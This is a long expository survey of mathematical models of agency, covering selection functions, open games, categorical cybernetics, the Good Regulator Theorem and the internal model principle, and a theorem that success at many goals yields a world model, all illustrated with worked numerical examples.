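| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 1, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Stay out | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |

Both firms maximise their own payoff. If the newcomer enters, the established firm compares 2 with 1 and sets a high price. If the newcomer stays out, it compares 4 with 3 and again sets a high price. So f(enter) = f(stay out) = high. The newcomer then compares 1 for entering with 0 for staying out, so a = enter. The product returns (enter, high), with payoffs of 1 and 2.

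Game theorists call this method backward induction, because it solves the last move first and then works back to the beginning. It rules out empty threats. The established firm would like to announce "if you enter, I will set a low price", because a newcomer who believed this would stay out and leave it with 4. The threat and the newcomer's decision to stay out form a Nash equilibrium, since neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. But once the newcomer has entered, carrying out the threat would cost the established firm 1. In a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, every player's plan is also best from each later point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The threat fails this condition, and it never enters the product's calculation because f contains only replies that the second player would choose.

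*Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2018) gives the general result for any finite number of players. If the players move in turn, see all earlier moves and maximise their own payoffs, the product of their selection functions returns the moves of some subgame perfect equilibrium. The result extends to infinitely many rounds when the payoff function is continuous, which roughly means that moves far enough in the future make little difference to the payoffs. Some textbooks deny that backward induction can work in infinite games, because there is no last move to start from.

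The formula doesn't involve maximising, so it applies equally to a player who wants to back the winner. *A Game-Theoretic Computational Interpretation of Proofs in Classical Analysis* (2012) lists uses outside game theory, in fixed-point theory, proof theory and backtracking, a search method in which a program abandons a partial solution that fails and tries another. Computer scientists also treat the type as a way of structuring programs, called the selection monad, and *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) bases a programming-language design on ideas from it.

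### When there are ties

The product becomes less useful when a player can be indifferent. Suppose the established firm in the market game now earns 2 after entry at either price. It may then reply to entry with either price, although it still prefers a high price if the newcomer stays out. This game has two subgame perfect equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the firm would reply to entry with a high price, so the newcomer enters and the play is (enter, high). In the other, it would reply with a low price, so the newcomer stays out and the play is (stay out, high).

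When selection functions return sets, f(x) is the set of acceptable replies to x. The first player needs a single outcome for each x, so the product combines the outcomes of those replies by a fixed rule, such as taking the highest or the lowest. It then returns every pair (x, y) in which x is an acceptable opening move and y is an acceptable reply to x.

If the rule takes the highest payoff, entering gets a value of 1, and the product returns (enter, high) and (enter, low). But (enter, low) is not an equilibrium play, because a newcomer who expected a low price would have stayed out. If the rule takes the lowest payoff, entering gets a value of −1, and the product returns only (stay out, high). No other rule does better, because the product doesn't record which reply made an opening move worth choosing. If entering counts as acceptable, the product includes both replies to it, and if not,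 the product leaves out (enter, high).

Bolt and colleagues prove that no way of combining the outcomes makes the product of argmax functions return exactly the subgame perfect plays of every game. They then find a weaker standard for what products of set-valued selection functions can compute. They call a player's move *rational* if it is acceptable under some plausible hypothesis about later replies, even if that hypothesis turns out to be wrong. This standard allows (enter, low), since the newcomer could reasonably have hoped for a high price. They show which selection functions have products that return exactly the rational plays, and give examples that correspond to removing strictly dominated strategies (strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do).

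### A constant function has the type too

A function that ignores its input and always returns "twitch" has the type (A → B) → A. So does argmin, which always picks the worst option. Suppose that an animal can go left or right and may find food or nothing. The four possible maps put food on both sides, on neither, only on the left or only on the right, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from maps to actions. When only one side has food, four of these functions always choose that side and four always choose the other. The remaining eight, including the two constant functions, choose the same side whether the food is on the left or the right. We therefore can't tell from the type alone whether the animal acts for the sake of food.

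The comments on *(A → B) → A* explain what information an agent needs beyond its type. No single program can have this type for every choice of A and B, because when A is empty there is no action to return. A programmer who knows one action but nothing about the outcomes can write only the function that always returns that action. A function whose choice depends on the model needs information about the outcomes, such as an ordering from worse to better. The type therefore allows an agent to have a goal but doesn't specify one. The coherence theorems address whether selection would favour an agent that ranks outcomes consistently.

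A better test of agency is whether the action changes when the map changes. The commuter passes because a new timetable would change when she leaves. The thermostat from earlier fails because, at any given temperature, its action is a constant function of the map. It switches on in a cold room even if someone has replaced the heater with a cooler.

Even a function that passes may not be an agent in the usual sense. Garrabrant suggests, as something of a stretch, that gradient descent has a similar type. It takes a map from small changes in a parameter to small changes in a score, and returns a small change in the parameter. For example, when minimising x² at x = 3, a small change dx alters the score by about 6 dx, and with a step size of 0.1 gradient descent returns −0.6. A commenter thought natural selection fits the same pattern, since it spreads mutations because of their effect on fitness.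 If so, the type covers the selection process as well as the systems it selects.

### Beliefs or reality

The input A → B can be either what the agent believes its actions lead to or what they actually lead to. Garrabrant first interprets the arrows as causal, so that the fact that A leads to B makes A happen. This interpretation uses the actual effects of actions, so *E. coli* fits the type quite well even if it has no beliefs. It swims up a sugar gradient because doing so leads to sugar, and natural selection connects the behavior to that result.

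This reading is hard to turn into a program because the program would need the true effects of its actions as an input, and a system inside the world has only its observations. Nobody can write a function that takes those observations and returns the true map from actions to effects. Any real version would return an estimate, so the program would again depend on beliefs.

On the belief reading, the input is a forecast. Since forecasts are uncertain, its type becomes A → ΔB, where ΔB is the set of probability distributions over outcomes. The agent also needs a way to get the forecast, and a single selection function doesn't provide one. The natural repair is to write the agent as a pair:

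choose: (A → ΔB) → A

learn: ((A → ΔB) → ℝ) → (A → ΔB).

The second function is also a selection function, but it selects among forecasts. Given a rule that scores every forecast against the data so far, it returns one forecast. The agent's goal is built into *choose* and its method of learning into *learn*.

Suppose a driver can take a bridge or a tunnel and has two forecasts. Both give the tunnel a 50% chance of getting her to work on time. One gives the bridge 80% and the other gives it 30%. She has taken the bridge five times and been on time once, a rate of 20%. If the score is the squared error for the bridge, the forecasts score (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 and (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. *Learn* returns the second forecast because its error is lower, and *choose* then picks the tunnel. Taking the tunnel doesn't change either score, because the scores count only bridge trips. More bridge trips would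 change the scores and could lead *learn* to return the other forecast.

Someone outside the pair still has to supply the scoring rule and update it with new observations. The product defined above can't join the two functions, because it requires both to work with the same set of outcomes, and *choose* works with distributions over what happens in the world while *learn* works with scores. The order in which the functions run and the way each result gets back to the agent have to be specified separately. Open games are one attempt to build such connections into the type.

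## How do open games and categorical cybernetics describe an agent?

In the market game, the established firm sees whether the newcomer has entered before it sets a price. Its selection function, argmax, has no input for this observation, so the product formula needs a separate map from prices to payoffs for each opening move. A selection function also has no output for passing payoffs back to earlier players.

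*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) builds these connections into the type. An *open game* is a piece of a game with typed inputs and outputs, through which a modeller can join it to other pieces. The method comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things with matching inputs and outputs combine. Later researchers extended the method to learning systems under the name *categorical cybernetics*.

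### The parts of an open game

An open game has the type (X, S) → (Y, R). Observations X come in and choices Y go out. Payoffs R come back from whatever happens next, and the game passes payoffs S back to whatever happened before. Inside it are four components:

- a set Σ of strategies;
- a *play* function, Σ × X → Y, which gives the choice that a strategy makes after an observation;
- a *coplay* function, Σ × X × R → S, which gives the payoff to pass back;
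- a *best-response* function, which takes a context and returns a relation on Σ, stating which strategies are acceptable replies to which.

A context now consists of the state x, which is what has already happened, and the continuation k: Y → R, which gives the payoff each choice would bring.

The simplest open game is a single decision. A strategy is a function σ from observations to choices, and it is acceptable in the context (x, k) if σ(x) is in argmax k. Any other selection function can replace argmax, so the definition also covers the judge who wants to back the winner. The established firm has two possible observations and two prices, so it has four strategies. One is "low price after entry, high price otherwise". If the newcomer has stayed out, this strategy is acceptable, because the firm sets a high price and earns 4 instead of 3. What the strategy would do after entry doesn't affect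 whether it is acceptable in this context.

A single decision passes nothing back, but other open games pass something back. Suppose a potter makes either a bowl or a vase and sells it through a shop. The shop charges 10 for a bowl and 20 for a vase, and keeps 30%. Its coplay function returns 7 for a bowl and 14 for a vase. The potter's continuation is therefore bowl ↦ 7, vase ↦ 14, which is all the potter needs to know about the shop and its customers.

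### Joining two players

When a game G with strategy σ comes before a game H with strategy τ, this calculation supplies G's continuation:

k′(y) = coplay_H(τ, y, k(play_H(τ, y))).

H observes y and makes its choice. The outside world's continuation k turns that choice into a payoff, and H's coplay function turns this payoff into the one that G receives. A pair of strategies (σ, τ) is an equilibrium if σ is acceptable to G given k′ and τ is acceptable to H given what G does.

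In the market game, the newcomer's choice goes both to the established firm and to the payoff table, and each player's payoff then returns to that player. Write q₁ and q₂ for the two payoffs. The newcomer's choice a and the firm's strategy τ form an equilibrium if

a maximises q₁(x, τ(x)) over the newcomer's choices x, and

τ(a) maximises q₂(a, y) over the prices y.

Of the eight possible pairs, three pass both tests:

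| Newcomer | Firm's price after entry | Firm's price otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | High | High |
| Enter | High | Low |
| Stay out | Low | High |

The last row is the empty threat, which the product of selection functions excluded. It reappears because the second condition tests the firm's strategy only at the newcomer's actual choice. Ghani and colleagues build Nash equilibrium into the definition of an open game and list other solution concepts as future work.

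The players can also move at the same time, which parallel composition represents. Each player's continuation holds the other's strategy fixed. The firm can no longer make its price depend on entry, so it has only two strategies. A high price is better whatever the newcomer does, and the newcomer's best reply to a high price is to enter, so (enter, high) is the only equilibrium.

Modellers can mix the two kinds of composition. In one example by Ghani and colleagues, a tyre monopolist sets a price, then two car makers see it and choose their output simultaneously.

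Holding the other player's strategy fixed also avoids the endless regress that Garrabrant found in matching pennies, because neither player has to work out how the other would respond. The joined game tests each pair of choices, and in matching pennies all four pairs fail. Ghani and colleagues cover only strategies that don't randomise, so their version gives this game no equilibrium.

Real payoff tables contain errors. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) counts a choice as approximately acceptable if it would be acceptable under some payoffs within ε of the stated ones. In the simultaneous market game, each player's better choice always beats the worse one by exactly 1. For any ε below 0.5, (enter, high) remains the only equilibrium. At 0.5, the better payoff can fall and the worse one rise until they tie, so an error of that size makes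 all four pairs acceptable.

Ghani proves that with finite sets of choices, approximating simultaneous players one by one gives the same equilibria as approximating the whole game, so an analyst can check each component separately. For games played in sequence, Ghani shows only that one of the two sets of equilibria contains the other.

### The parameter port

With the strategy held fixed, the play and coplay functions form what category theorists call a *lens*: a forward function X → Y and a backward function X × R → S. An *optic* generalises this by letting the forward half store some information for the backward half to use. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, add a port for parameters, which gives a lens two further types, P and Q:

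forward: P × X → Y

backward: P × X × R → Q × S.

P contains the parameters, and Q contains feedback about them. These are strategies and payoffs in a game, or weights and the changes to them computed during training in a neural network. The agent supplies the parameter and receives the feedback through the port formed by P and Q. A set-valued selection function attached to this port specifies which parameters the agent finds acceptable.

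This arrangement separates a decision from the agent who makes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Ghani and colleagues use, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a separate agent at each port maximises its own payoff, both defect. Capucci and colleagues keep the same decisions and payoffs but connect both ports to one agent who maximises the sum of the payoffs. The sum is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so this agent cooperates in both positions.

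The original open games don't always record how many agents there are. To make composition work neatly, Ghani and colleagues treat two games as equal if their strategies correspond and behave alike. The prisoner's dilemma then equals a game in which one player picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that number, because each game has four strategies, one of which is always best. They note that a more elaborate version of the mathematics distinguishes the two games.

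The parameter port doesn't show whether a system really contains an agent, though. Capucci and colleagues remark that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. A thermostat's switch, for example, is a function of the set point and the temperature. A modeller can draw this same function with the set point as a parameter that the householder controls, or as an ordinary input beside the temperature.

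### Gradient descent and value iteration

A neural network fits the same form. Take a network with one weight p that multiplies its input x, where p = 2, x = 3 and the correct output is 9. The forward function gives 6, an error of −3. If the loss is half the squared error, the backward function returns a gradient of −3 × 3 = −9 for the weight and −3 × 2 = −6 for the input. The input gradient goes to the preceding layer, just as the shop's payment goes to the potter. Gradient descent, attached at the parameter port, replaces p with p − α × gradient. With α = 0.1, the new weight is 2.9 and the network outputs 8.7.

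Changing what is attached at the port can change a network's goal. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to make fake images and a discriminator to assign each image a cost, with low costs for realistic ones. Capucci and colleagues attach gradient descent to the generator and gradient ascent to the discriminator. Both use the same training signal, but the generator lowers the cost of fake images while the discriminator raises it. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for real images and once for fakes. The copies share one set of weights, and their gradients are added, much as the single agent in the prisoner's dilemma adds two payoffs.

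Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, extend the approach to agents that learn from rewards. They begin with value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate V(s) of the long-run reward from each state s. For a fixed policy, the update is

V(s) ← expected value of r + γV(s′),

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. This is an optic. Its forward half goes from s to s′ and its backward half turns the value v of s′ into r + γv. Joining V to the optic gives the updated estimate.

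Suppose a robot moves from "far" to "near" for no reward, then from "near" to its charger for a reward of 10, and receives nothing afterwards. If γ is 0.9 and all values start at zero, the first update gives V(near) = 10, and the second gives V(far) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. With finitely many states and γ below 1, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge. This standard argument about the update rule is still needed when the rule is drawn as an optic.

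The policy improvement step picks the action with the highest expected value, so it contains argmax. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that this step doesn't come from an optic in the way the value update does. They can still include it in a larger diagram as a separate component.

Their diagrams show a structural difference between two common learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. Q-learning has a second, internal policy, which chooses an action that the agent may never perform. Both algorithms store a table Q(s, a) of estimated values for taking action a in state s. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where going left has a value of 4 and going right has a value of 10. It explores by going left. With a discount factor of 0.9, SARSA uses the value of going left and updates its estimate for the previous action towards 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Q-learning uses the value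 of the best action, going right, and updates the same estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

If there is only one possible action, the same diagram describes a system that just predicts rewards. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto suggest calling such a system an observer instead of an agent.

### Interfaces that change with the situation

All these interfaces offer the same set of actions in every state. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) asks how to model an agent getting on a bicycle, which changes what it can do and sense. Active inference is a theory in which an agent predicts its observations and acts to reduce the gap between the world it infers and the world it expects.

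Smithe writes changing interfaces as polynomials. Suppose a program works with one file. If it observes that the file is closed, it can only open it. If it observes that the file is open, it can read, write or close it. The interface is y¹ + y³, where each term represents an observation and its exponent is the number of available actions. There are 1 × 3 = 3 rules that pick one valid action for each observation. If all four actions were allowed after either observation, there would be 4² = 16 rules, and 13 of them would sometimes attempt something impossible. A type checker could reject all 13 before the program ran, but it wouldn't stop the program from writing the wrong text to an open file.

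Smithe defines an agent as a generative model together with a controller. For a fixed set of observations O and actions A, the generative model has a set of hidden states S and two parts:

predict: S → O

transition: S × A → ΔS.

The controller holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over S, and also has two parts:

act: ΔS × O → A

infer: ΔS × O → ΔS.

Each new observation enters through *infer* and changes the agent's belief, a connection that *choose* and *learn* lacked in the previous section. Smithe also defines manager agents, which join several lower-level agents into a system with a single outer interface.

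Goals would be formal predicates, statements that a system can satisfy, perhaps to a degree. One might be "the file is closed whenever the program stops". A program could satisfy this when it runs alone but fail when a second program can reopen the file, so the test has to account for what the system is connected to. Smithe hopes that such predicates will help verify that AI systems are safe, but the paper announces work in progress and only sketches the logic. Its basic example is a prior distribution over states, which is not a goal.

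*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses polynomial interfaces to describe both gene networks and software agents. It claims that the two can share a description at this level, not that they are the same kind of physical system. A shared interface is weak evidence about how either system acquired it, since evolution shaped the gene network and programmers may have written the agent's interface by hand.

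### What a selection theorem would have to add

None of these works proves that a selection process produces the types of system the work defines. Their theorems are mostly about joining parts together. Ghani and colleagues, for instance, show that suitably joined decisions have the same Nash equilibria as ordinary simultaneous and sequential games, but they define the players as having strategies and selection functions. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto likewise start with an agent that already has a learning rule. They assume that rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action, which excludes Newcomb's problem, where Bell and colleagues found that value-based learning can settle on a worse policy.

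The definitions are also easy to satisfy. Ghani and colleagues place no general conditions on the four components of an open game, so a rock can be modelled as one whose only strategy is acceptable in every context. They call such a game strategically trivial, or zero-player.

A thermostat meets Smithe's definition, even though the definition looks more demanding. The thermostat's generative model can have a single hidden state and always predict a reading of 18°C. Only one belief is then possible, so *infer* always returns it, and *act* switches the heater on below 20°C and off otherwise. Smithe intends the controller to reduce the gap between expectation and inference, but the formal definition doesn't require this or an accurate model.

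Memory alone doesn't make the type informative either. Any policy that depends on past observations can be written as a machine whose internal state is the entire history. The machine adds each new observation to the history and looks up the next action.

A selection theorem would have to start with a policy and assume only that it takes in observations and outputs actions. It would have to specify a selection pressure and a class of environments, then show that policies that do well have a state that works as a belief and a model that predicts the results of actions. For the thermostat, this would mean finding a range of rooms and heaters in which a device that always predicts 18°C does worse than one that models how quickly the room warms. To show that the model is implemented as a part of the device, the theorem would also have to rule out a lookup table that switches the heater at the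 same moments.

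## Why would a regulator need a model of what it regulates?

A regulator is a system that holds some outcome steady while its surroundings vary, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that a regulator can be both successful and simple only if it models the thing it regulates. They concluded that a brain that keeps its owner alive efficiently must learn by forming a model of its environment. Such a result would be a selection theorem of the kind described as missing in the last section, because it infers that a system has a particular part, a model, from how well the system performs.

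Their result, the Good Regulator Theorem, has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. The regulator sees S and follows a rule P(R | S), which may be random. Conant and Ashby count it as successful if the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)),

is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

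Suppose that a greenhouse controller has four possible actions and the weather has three equally likely states.

| | Frost | Mild | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | right | hot | hot |
| Nothing | cold | right | hot |
| Fan | cold | cold | right |
| Chiller | cold | cold | cold |

A controller that does nothing in mild weather, runs the fan in heat, and tosses a coin in frost to decide whether to run the heater produces the outcome "right" with probability 5/6 and "cold" with probability 1/6. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the controller always runs the heater in frost, the entropy falls to zero.

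The proof generalises this step. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common overall lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessarily complex. The regulator's action is then a deterministic function of the system's state, R = h(S). They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

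### A controller that ignores the weather

A controller that always runs the chiller also satisfies the theorem. Its action is constant, which makes it a deterministic function of the weather, and the greenhouse is always cold, so the entropy is zero. But nobody could learn anything about the weather from watching the controller. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes the same objection to reading the theorem as a result about models.

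The chiller also kills the plants, yet it meets the criterion that Conant and Ashby openly state, because low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable. Wentworth answered a similar complaint in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* by saying that one can define an outcome variable whose entropy is lowest when expected utility is highest, though he added that the 1970 proof doesn't cover this construction. Even a better criterion wouldn't rule out the constant policy. If good insulation kept the greenhouse at the right temperature in all weathers, a controller that did nothing would be optimal by any standard.

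Even a controller that responds to the weather doesn't have to infer anything, because the theorem assumes it receives the system's state as an input. A device that copies its input to its output would count as a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth writes that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any maths paper he has come across.

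His first repair has the regulator maximise expected utility using data X, which may only partly reveal S. The best action then depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the data. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation treats them alike. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result for entropy, and points out that all these versions concern only behaviour. The regulator acts as a system that computed the posterior would, but it could do so from a lookup table.

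### The Gooder Regulator Theorem

Wentworth's second repair adds a memory. Early data X arrives, and the regulator stores something about it, M. Later information Y then sets the task, and the regulator chooses its action from M and Y alone:

X → M

(M, Y) → R.

A bettor reads a barometer in the evening and makes one mark on a slip of paper. The next morning he has only the slip. He learns the price of a ticket that pays 10 if it rains, and decides whether to buy it. The probability of rain is 0.9 if the barometer was falling, 0.6 if it was steady and 0.3 if it was rising.

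If the price is always 5, he should buy whenever the probability of rain is above 0.5. He needs only two marks, one for "buy" and one for "refuse", and the slip doesn't have to show whether the barometer is falling or steady. But suppose the price is sometimes 5 and sometimes 7.

| Barometer | Probability of rain | At a price of 5 | At a price of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.9 | buy | refuse only at a loss: buy |
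| Steady | 0.6 | buy | refuse |
| Rising | 0.3 | refuse | refuse |

All three rows now differ, so he needs three marks. If he used the same mark for "falling" and "steady", he would have to make the same choice after both readings when the price is 7. If he bought, he would lose 1 on average after a steady barometer. If he refused, he would miss an expected gain of 2 after a falling one.

The general argument has the same two halves. If two observations give different posteriors, and some later task has a different best action under each, then an optimal regulator must store them differently. If they give the same posterior, storing them differently wastes memory. Suppose the bettor also notices whether the evening sky is red or grey, and the colour adds nothing to what the barometer tells him. He now has six possible observations but still only three posteriors, so three marks are enough.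 When the later tasks are varied enough to separate every pair of posteriors, the smallest sufficient memory satisfies

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | X = x) = P(S | X = x′).

The two prices happen to be enough for these three readings. A barometer that could also indicate a 65% chance of rain would need a fourth mark only if the price sometimes fell between 6 and 6.5.

The theorem requires optimal decisions, varied tasks and a penalty for storage. The storage penalty matters least. Without it, the bettor could write down the barometer reading and the colour of the sky, and the slip would still determine the posterior but would contain other information too. Optimality is harder to give up. If the price is 7 on only one morning in a hundred and the three readings are equally common, a bettor who merges "falling" and "steady" and always buys on either loses about 0.003 a day, which a noisy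 selection process could easily miss. Nayebi's theorem on memory, by contrast, allows for bounded regret.

The largest assumption is the causal diagram, in which a separate memory, M, is the only route from the early data to the action. A bettor who can look at the barometer again in the morning doesn't need the slip. In terms of the type signature, Wentworth assumes the interfaces and derives part of the representation, namely what the memory must distinguish. He leaves the embedding, or which physical thing is M, to whoever applies the theorem.

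Even then, the slip need not have the number 0.6 written on it. The marks could be A, B and C, and a stranger would need to know how barometers relate to rain to interpret them. If the price can take any value, we can recover the probability from the bettor's behaviour, because after a steady barometer the bettor will buy at any price below 6 and at none above it. But this probability is a belief about the state of the system. A world model, in the sense used here, also determines what would follow from each action, and the theorem establishes that only if S includes those facts. Richens and colleagues instead derive the facts about actions from success at many goals.

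A commenter on Wentworth's post hoped the theorem would show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks build and use internal models. Another commenter matched the training data to X, the weights to M, and new test inputs to part of the later task. Wentworth thought the argument would apply to most architectures, though matching each one to the diagram would take careful work. The bottleneck plausibly matches, since a deployed network usually can't consult its training data. The rest of the match is weaker, because training seldom reaches an exact optimum and the weights may store much that no task requires.

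### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that sense a disturbance before it does any damage. They thought it primitive to correct an error only after it occurs, as a cow's brain does when it raises heat production after the blood has cooled. Control engineers routinely rely on error feedback, and they have their own theorem about models, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Wonham (2018) states it informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, writing that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it is meant to track.

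A car's cruise control might need to supply 100 extra units of force to hold the target speed on a long hill. If it supplies 20 units for each km/h that the car is below the target, the car settles at 5 km/h too slow, because only a shortfall of 5 km/h produces 100 units. A stronger response shrinks the error but doesn't remove it. An integrator can remove it by adding to the force a stored number that rises while the car is too slow and falls while it is too fast. If the controller is tuned so that the speed settles, it can settle only at the target, because any error would keep changing the stored number. The stored number is then 100. On a steeper hill that required 150 extra units, it would settle at 150.

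The integrator is the internal model because, with no error to correct, its output stays constant, as does the slope of the hill. On a rolling road, where the load rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller would instead need a component that can oscillate at the same rate. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) states the general requirement that the system must contain a subsystem that can itself generate every disturbance in the class.

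As with the bettor's prices, the controller needs a model because conditions vary. A designer who knew the hill in advance could have added a fixed 100 units of force and got zero error without an integrator, but with that same force the car would run 2.5 km/h too slow on the steeper hill. Wonham distinguishes two claims. If the controller already works by error feedback, perfect regulation implies an internal model. Regulation that must also stay perfect when the system's parameters change implies both error feedback and an internal model.

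*E. coli* faces a similar problem because its tumbling rate returns to a baseline at any steady level of sugar. According to *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010), the internal model principle requires integral feedback for adaptation to constant signals, but the integrator may appear only after a change of variables. A biologist might therefore find no single molecule whose concentration represents the integrator's value.

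Wonham also gives an abstract version for systems with finitely many states. Let x be the joint state of the controller and everything else, α(x) the next joint state, and γ(x) the controller's part of x. Then, as long as regulation is perfect, the controller has a rule of its own, ᾱ, with

γ(α(x)) = ᾱ(γ(x)).

Letting the whole system take a step and then looking at the controller gives the same result as looking at the controller first and letting it take a step by itself. Much of this follows directly from the conditions. One condition is that inside the target set, the controller's next state depends only on its current one. Another, detectability, is that the sequence of controller states distinguishes the relevant joint states.

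In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider the first condition strong, because a controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin must go on reacting to it. The thermostat fails the condition even without noise. Suppose the room warms by 1°C a minute with the heater on, cools by 1°C a minute with it off, and may be anywhere from 18 to 21°C. If the heater is on at 18°C, the next reading is 19°C and it stays on, but if it is on at 19°C, the next reading is 20°C and it switches off. The heater's next state therefore depends on the room's temperature even when that temperature is within the target.

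When the conditions do hold, Baltieri and colleagues show that one can interpret the controller's states as beliefs. Each state stands for the set of outside states compatible with it, so a stored value of 100 represents the belief that the hill requires 100 units. These beliefs are limited, because observations never change how they update.

### Beliefs assigned by an observer

The same four researchers then dropped the special conditions in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts with an agent and an environment that change in discrete, deterministic steps, and a set of good joint states. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of good joint states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The good states can concern the agent's own body as well as its surroundings.

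From a regulating set, an observer can assign a belief to each state x of the agent:

B(x) = the set of all environment states y such that (x, y) is in the regulating set.

For the thermostat, one regulating set contains only "heater on, 19°C" and "heater off, 20°C", since each leads to the other. So B(on) = {19} and B(off) = {20}. The observer can describe the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19°C, switching the heater on, correctly expecting 20°C, and then updating its belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can give it beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and an update may lose information but may not rule out anything that could be true.

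The observer has a lot of freedom. Adding "on, 18°C" and "off, 21°C" gives another regulating set, and B(on) becomes {18, 19}, which is a vaguer belief for the same device. If the thermostat moves to a room that warms and cools by 2°C a minute, the temperature can alternate between 19 and 21°C, and B(off) becomes {21}. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed, and the observer supplied the model of the room both times.

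The Good Regulator Theorem shows only that the model is representable, which is why it can cover every good regulator in its setting. The internal model principle excludes many controllers, but where it applies, the controller's state changes in step with the outside world, and someone who knows the joint dynamics can infer one from the other. The Gooder Regulator Theorem has the most specific conclusion about a system's internals, because it specifies what a particular part must distinguish. It reaches that conclusion by assuming that the part exists, and it requires little of a thermostat with a single fixed task.

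Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that a designer should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues say that their own theorem does not support this inference, and they give a doorstop as the counterexample. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can assign it only one belief, which never changes, however complicated its surroundings. A detective's beliefs change with each clue and guide the search for the next one. Both meet the definition of a good regulator with a model, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of where a system falls between the two.

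## Does success at many goals require a world model?

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals, one can calculate from its policy how its environment behaves. Their theorem responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings and reacting to them doesn't need to store a description of them. Many later AI systems seem to support Brooks, because they handle a wide range of tasks without a separate part that predicts what will happen next. But the theorem applies whether or not anyone designed the agent to have a world model.

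### What the agent has to be good at

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The last condition rules out permanent damage, so the theorem doesn't cover a maintenance robot that can wreck a machine beyond repair.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far as inputs. This leaves open whether the agent has any goal of its own. The simplest goals require certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. For example, "Eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has depth 2. A goal can also include alternatives, such as either repairing a machine or alerting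 an engineer.

Suppose that on every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The theorem then states that the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Greater depth can make up for unreliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 901 has the same error bound as one with δ = 0.1 at depth 101. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that the error shrinks with depth even for agents that usually fail.

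### Either-or goals

Suppose that each time a robot turns a bolt, the bolt comes loose with probability 0.9. An outsider who doesn't know this probability can set the robot goals. She asks it to raise one arm and then turn the bolt ten times, tightening it again between tries. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the bolt comes loose at most k times, or if it raises its right arm and the bolt comes loose more than k times.

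The robot commits to a result by raising an arm before it has turned the bolt. Each try succeeds with the same probability whatever the robot does, so it can't influence the count afterwards and should pick the more probable result.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better arm to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |

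A perfect robot switches arms at k = 9, so the outsider estimates the probability as 9/10. She only needs to know which arm the robot would raise for each k, and never has to see it turn the bolt.

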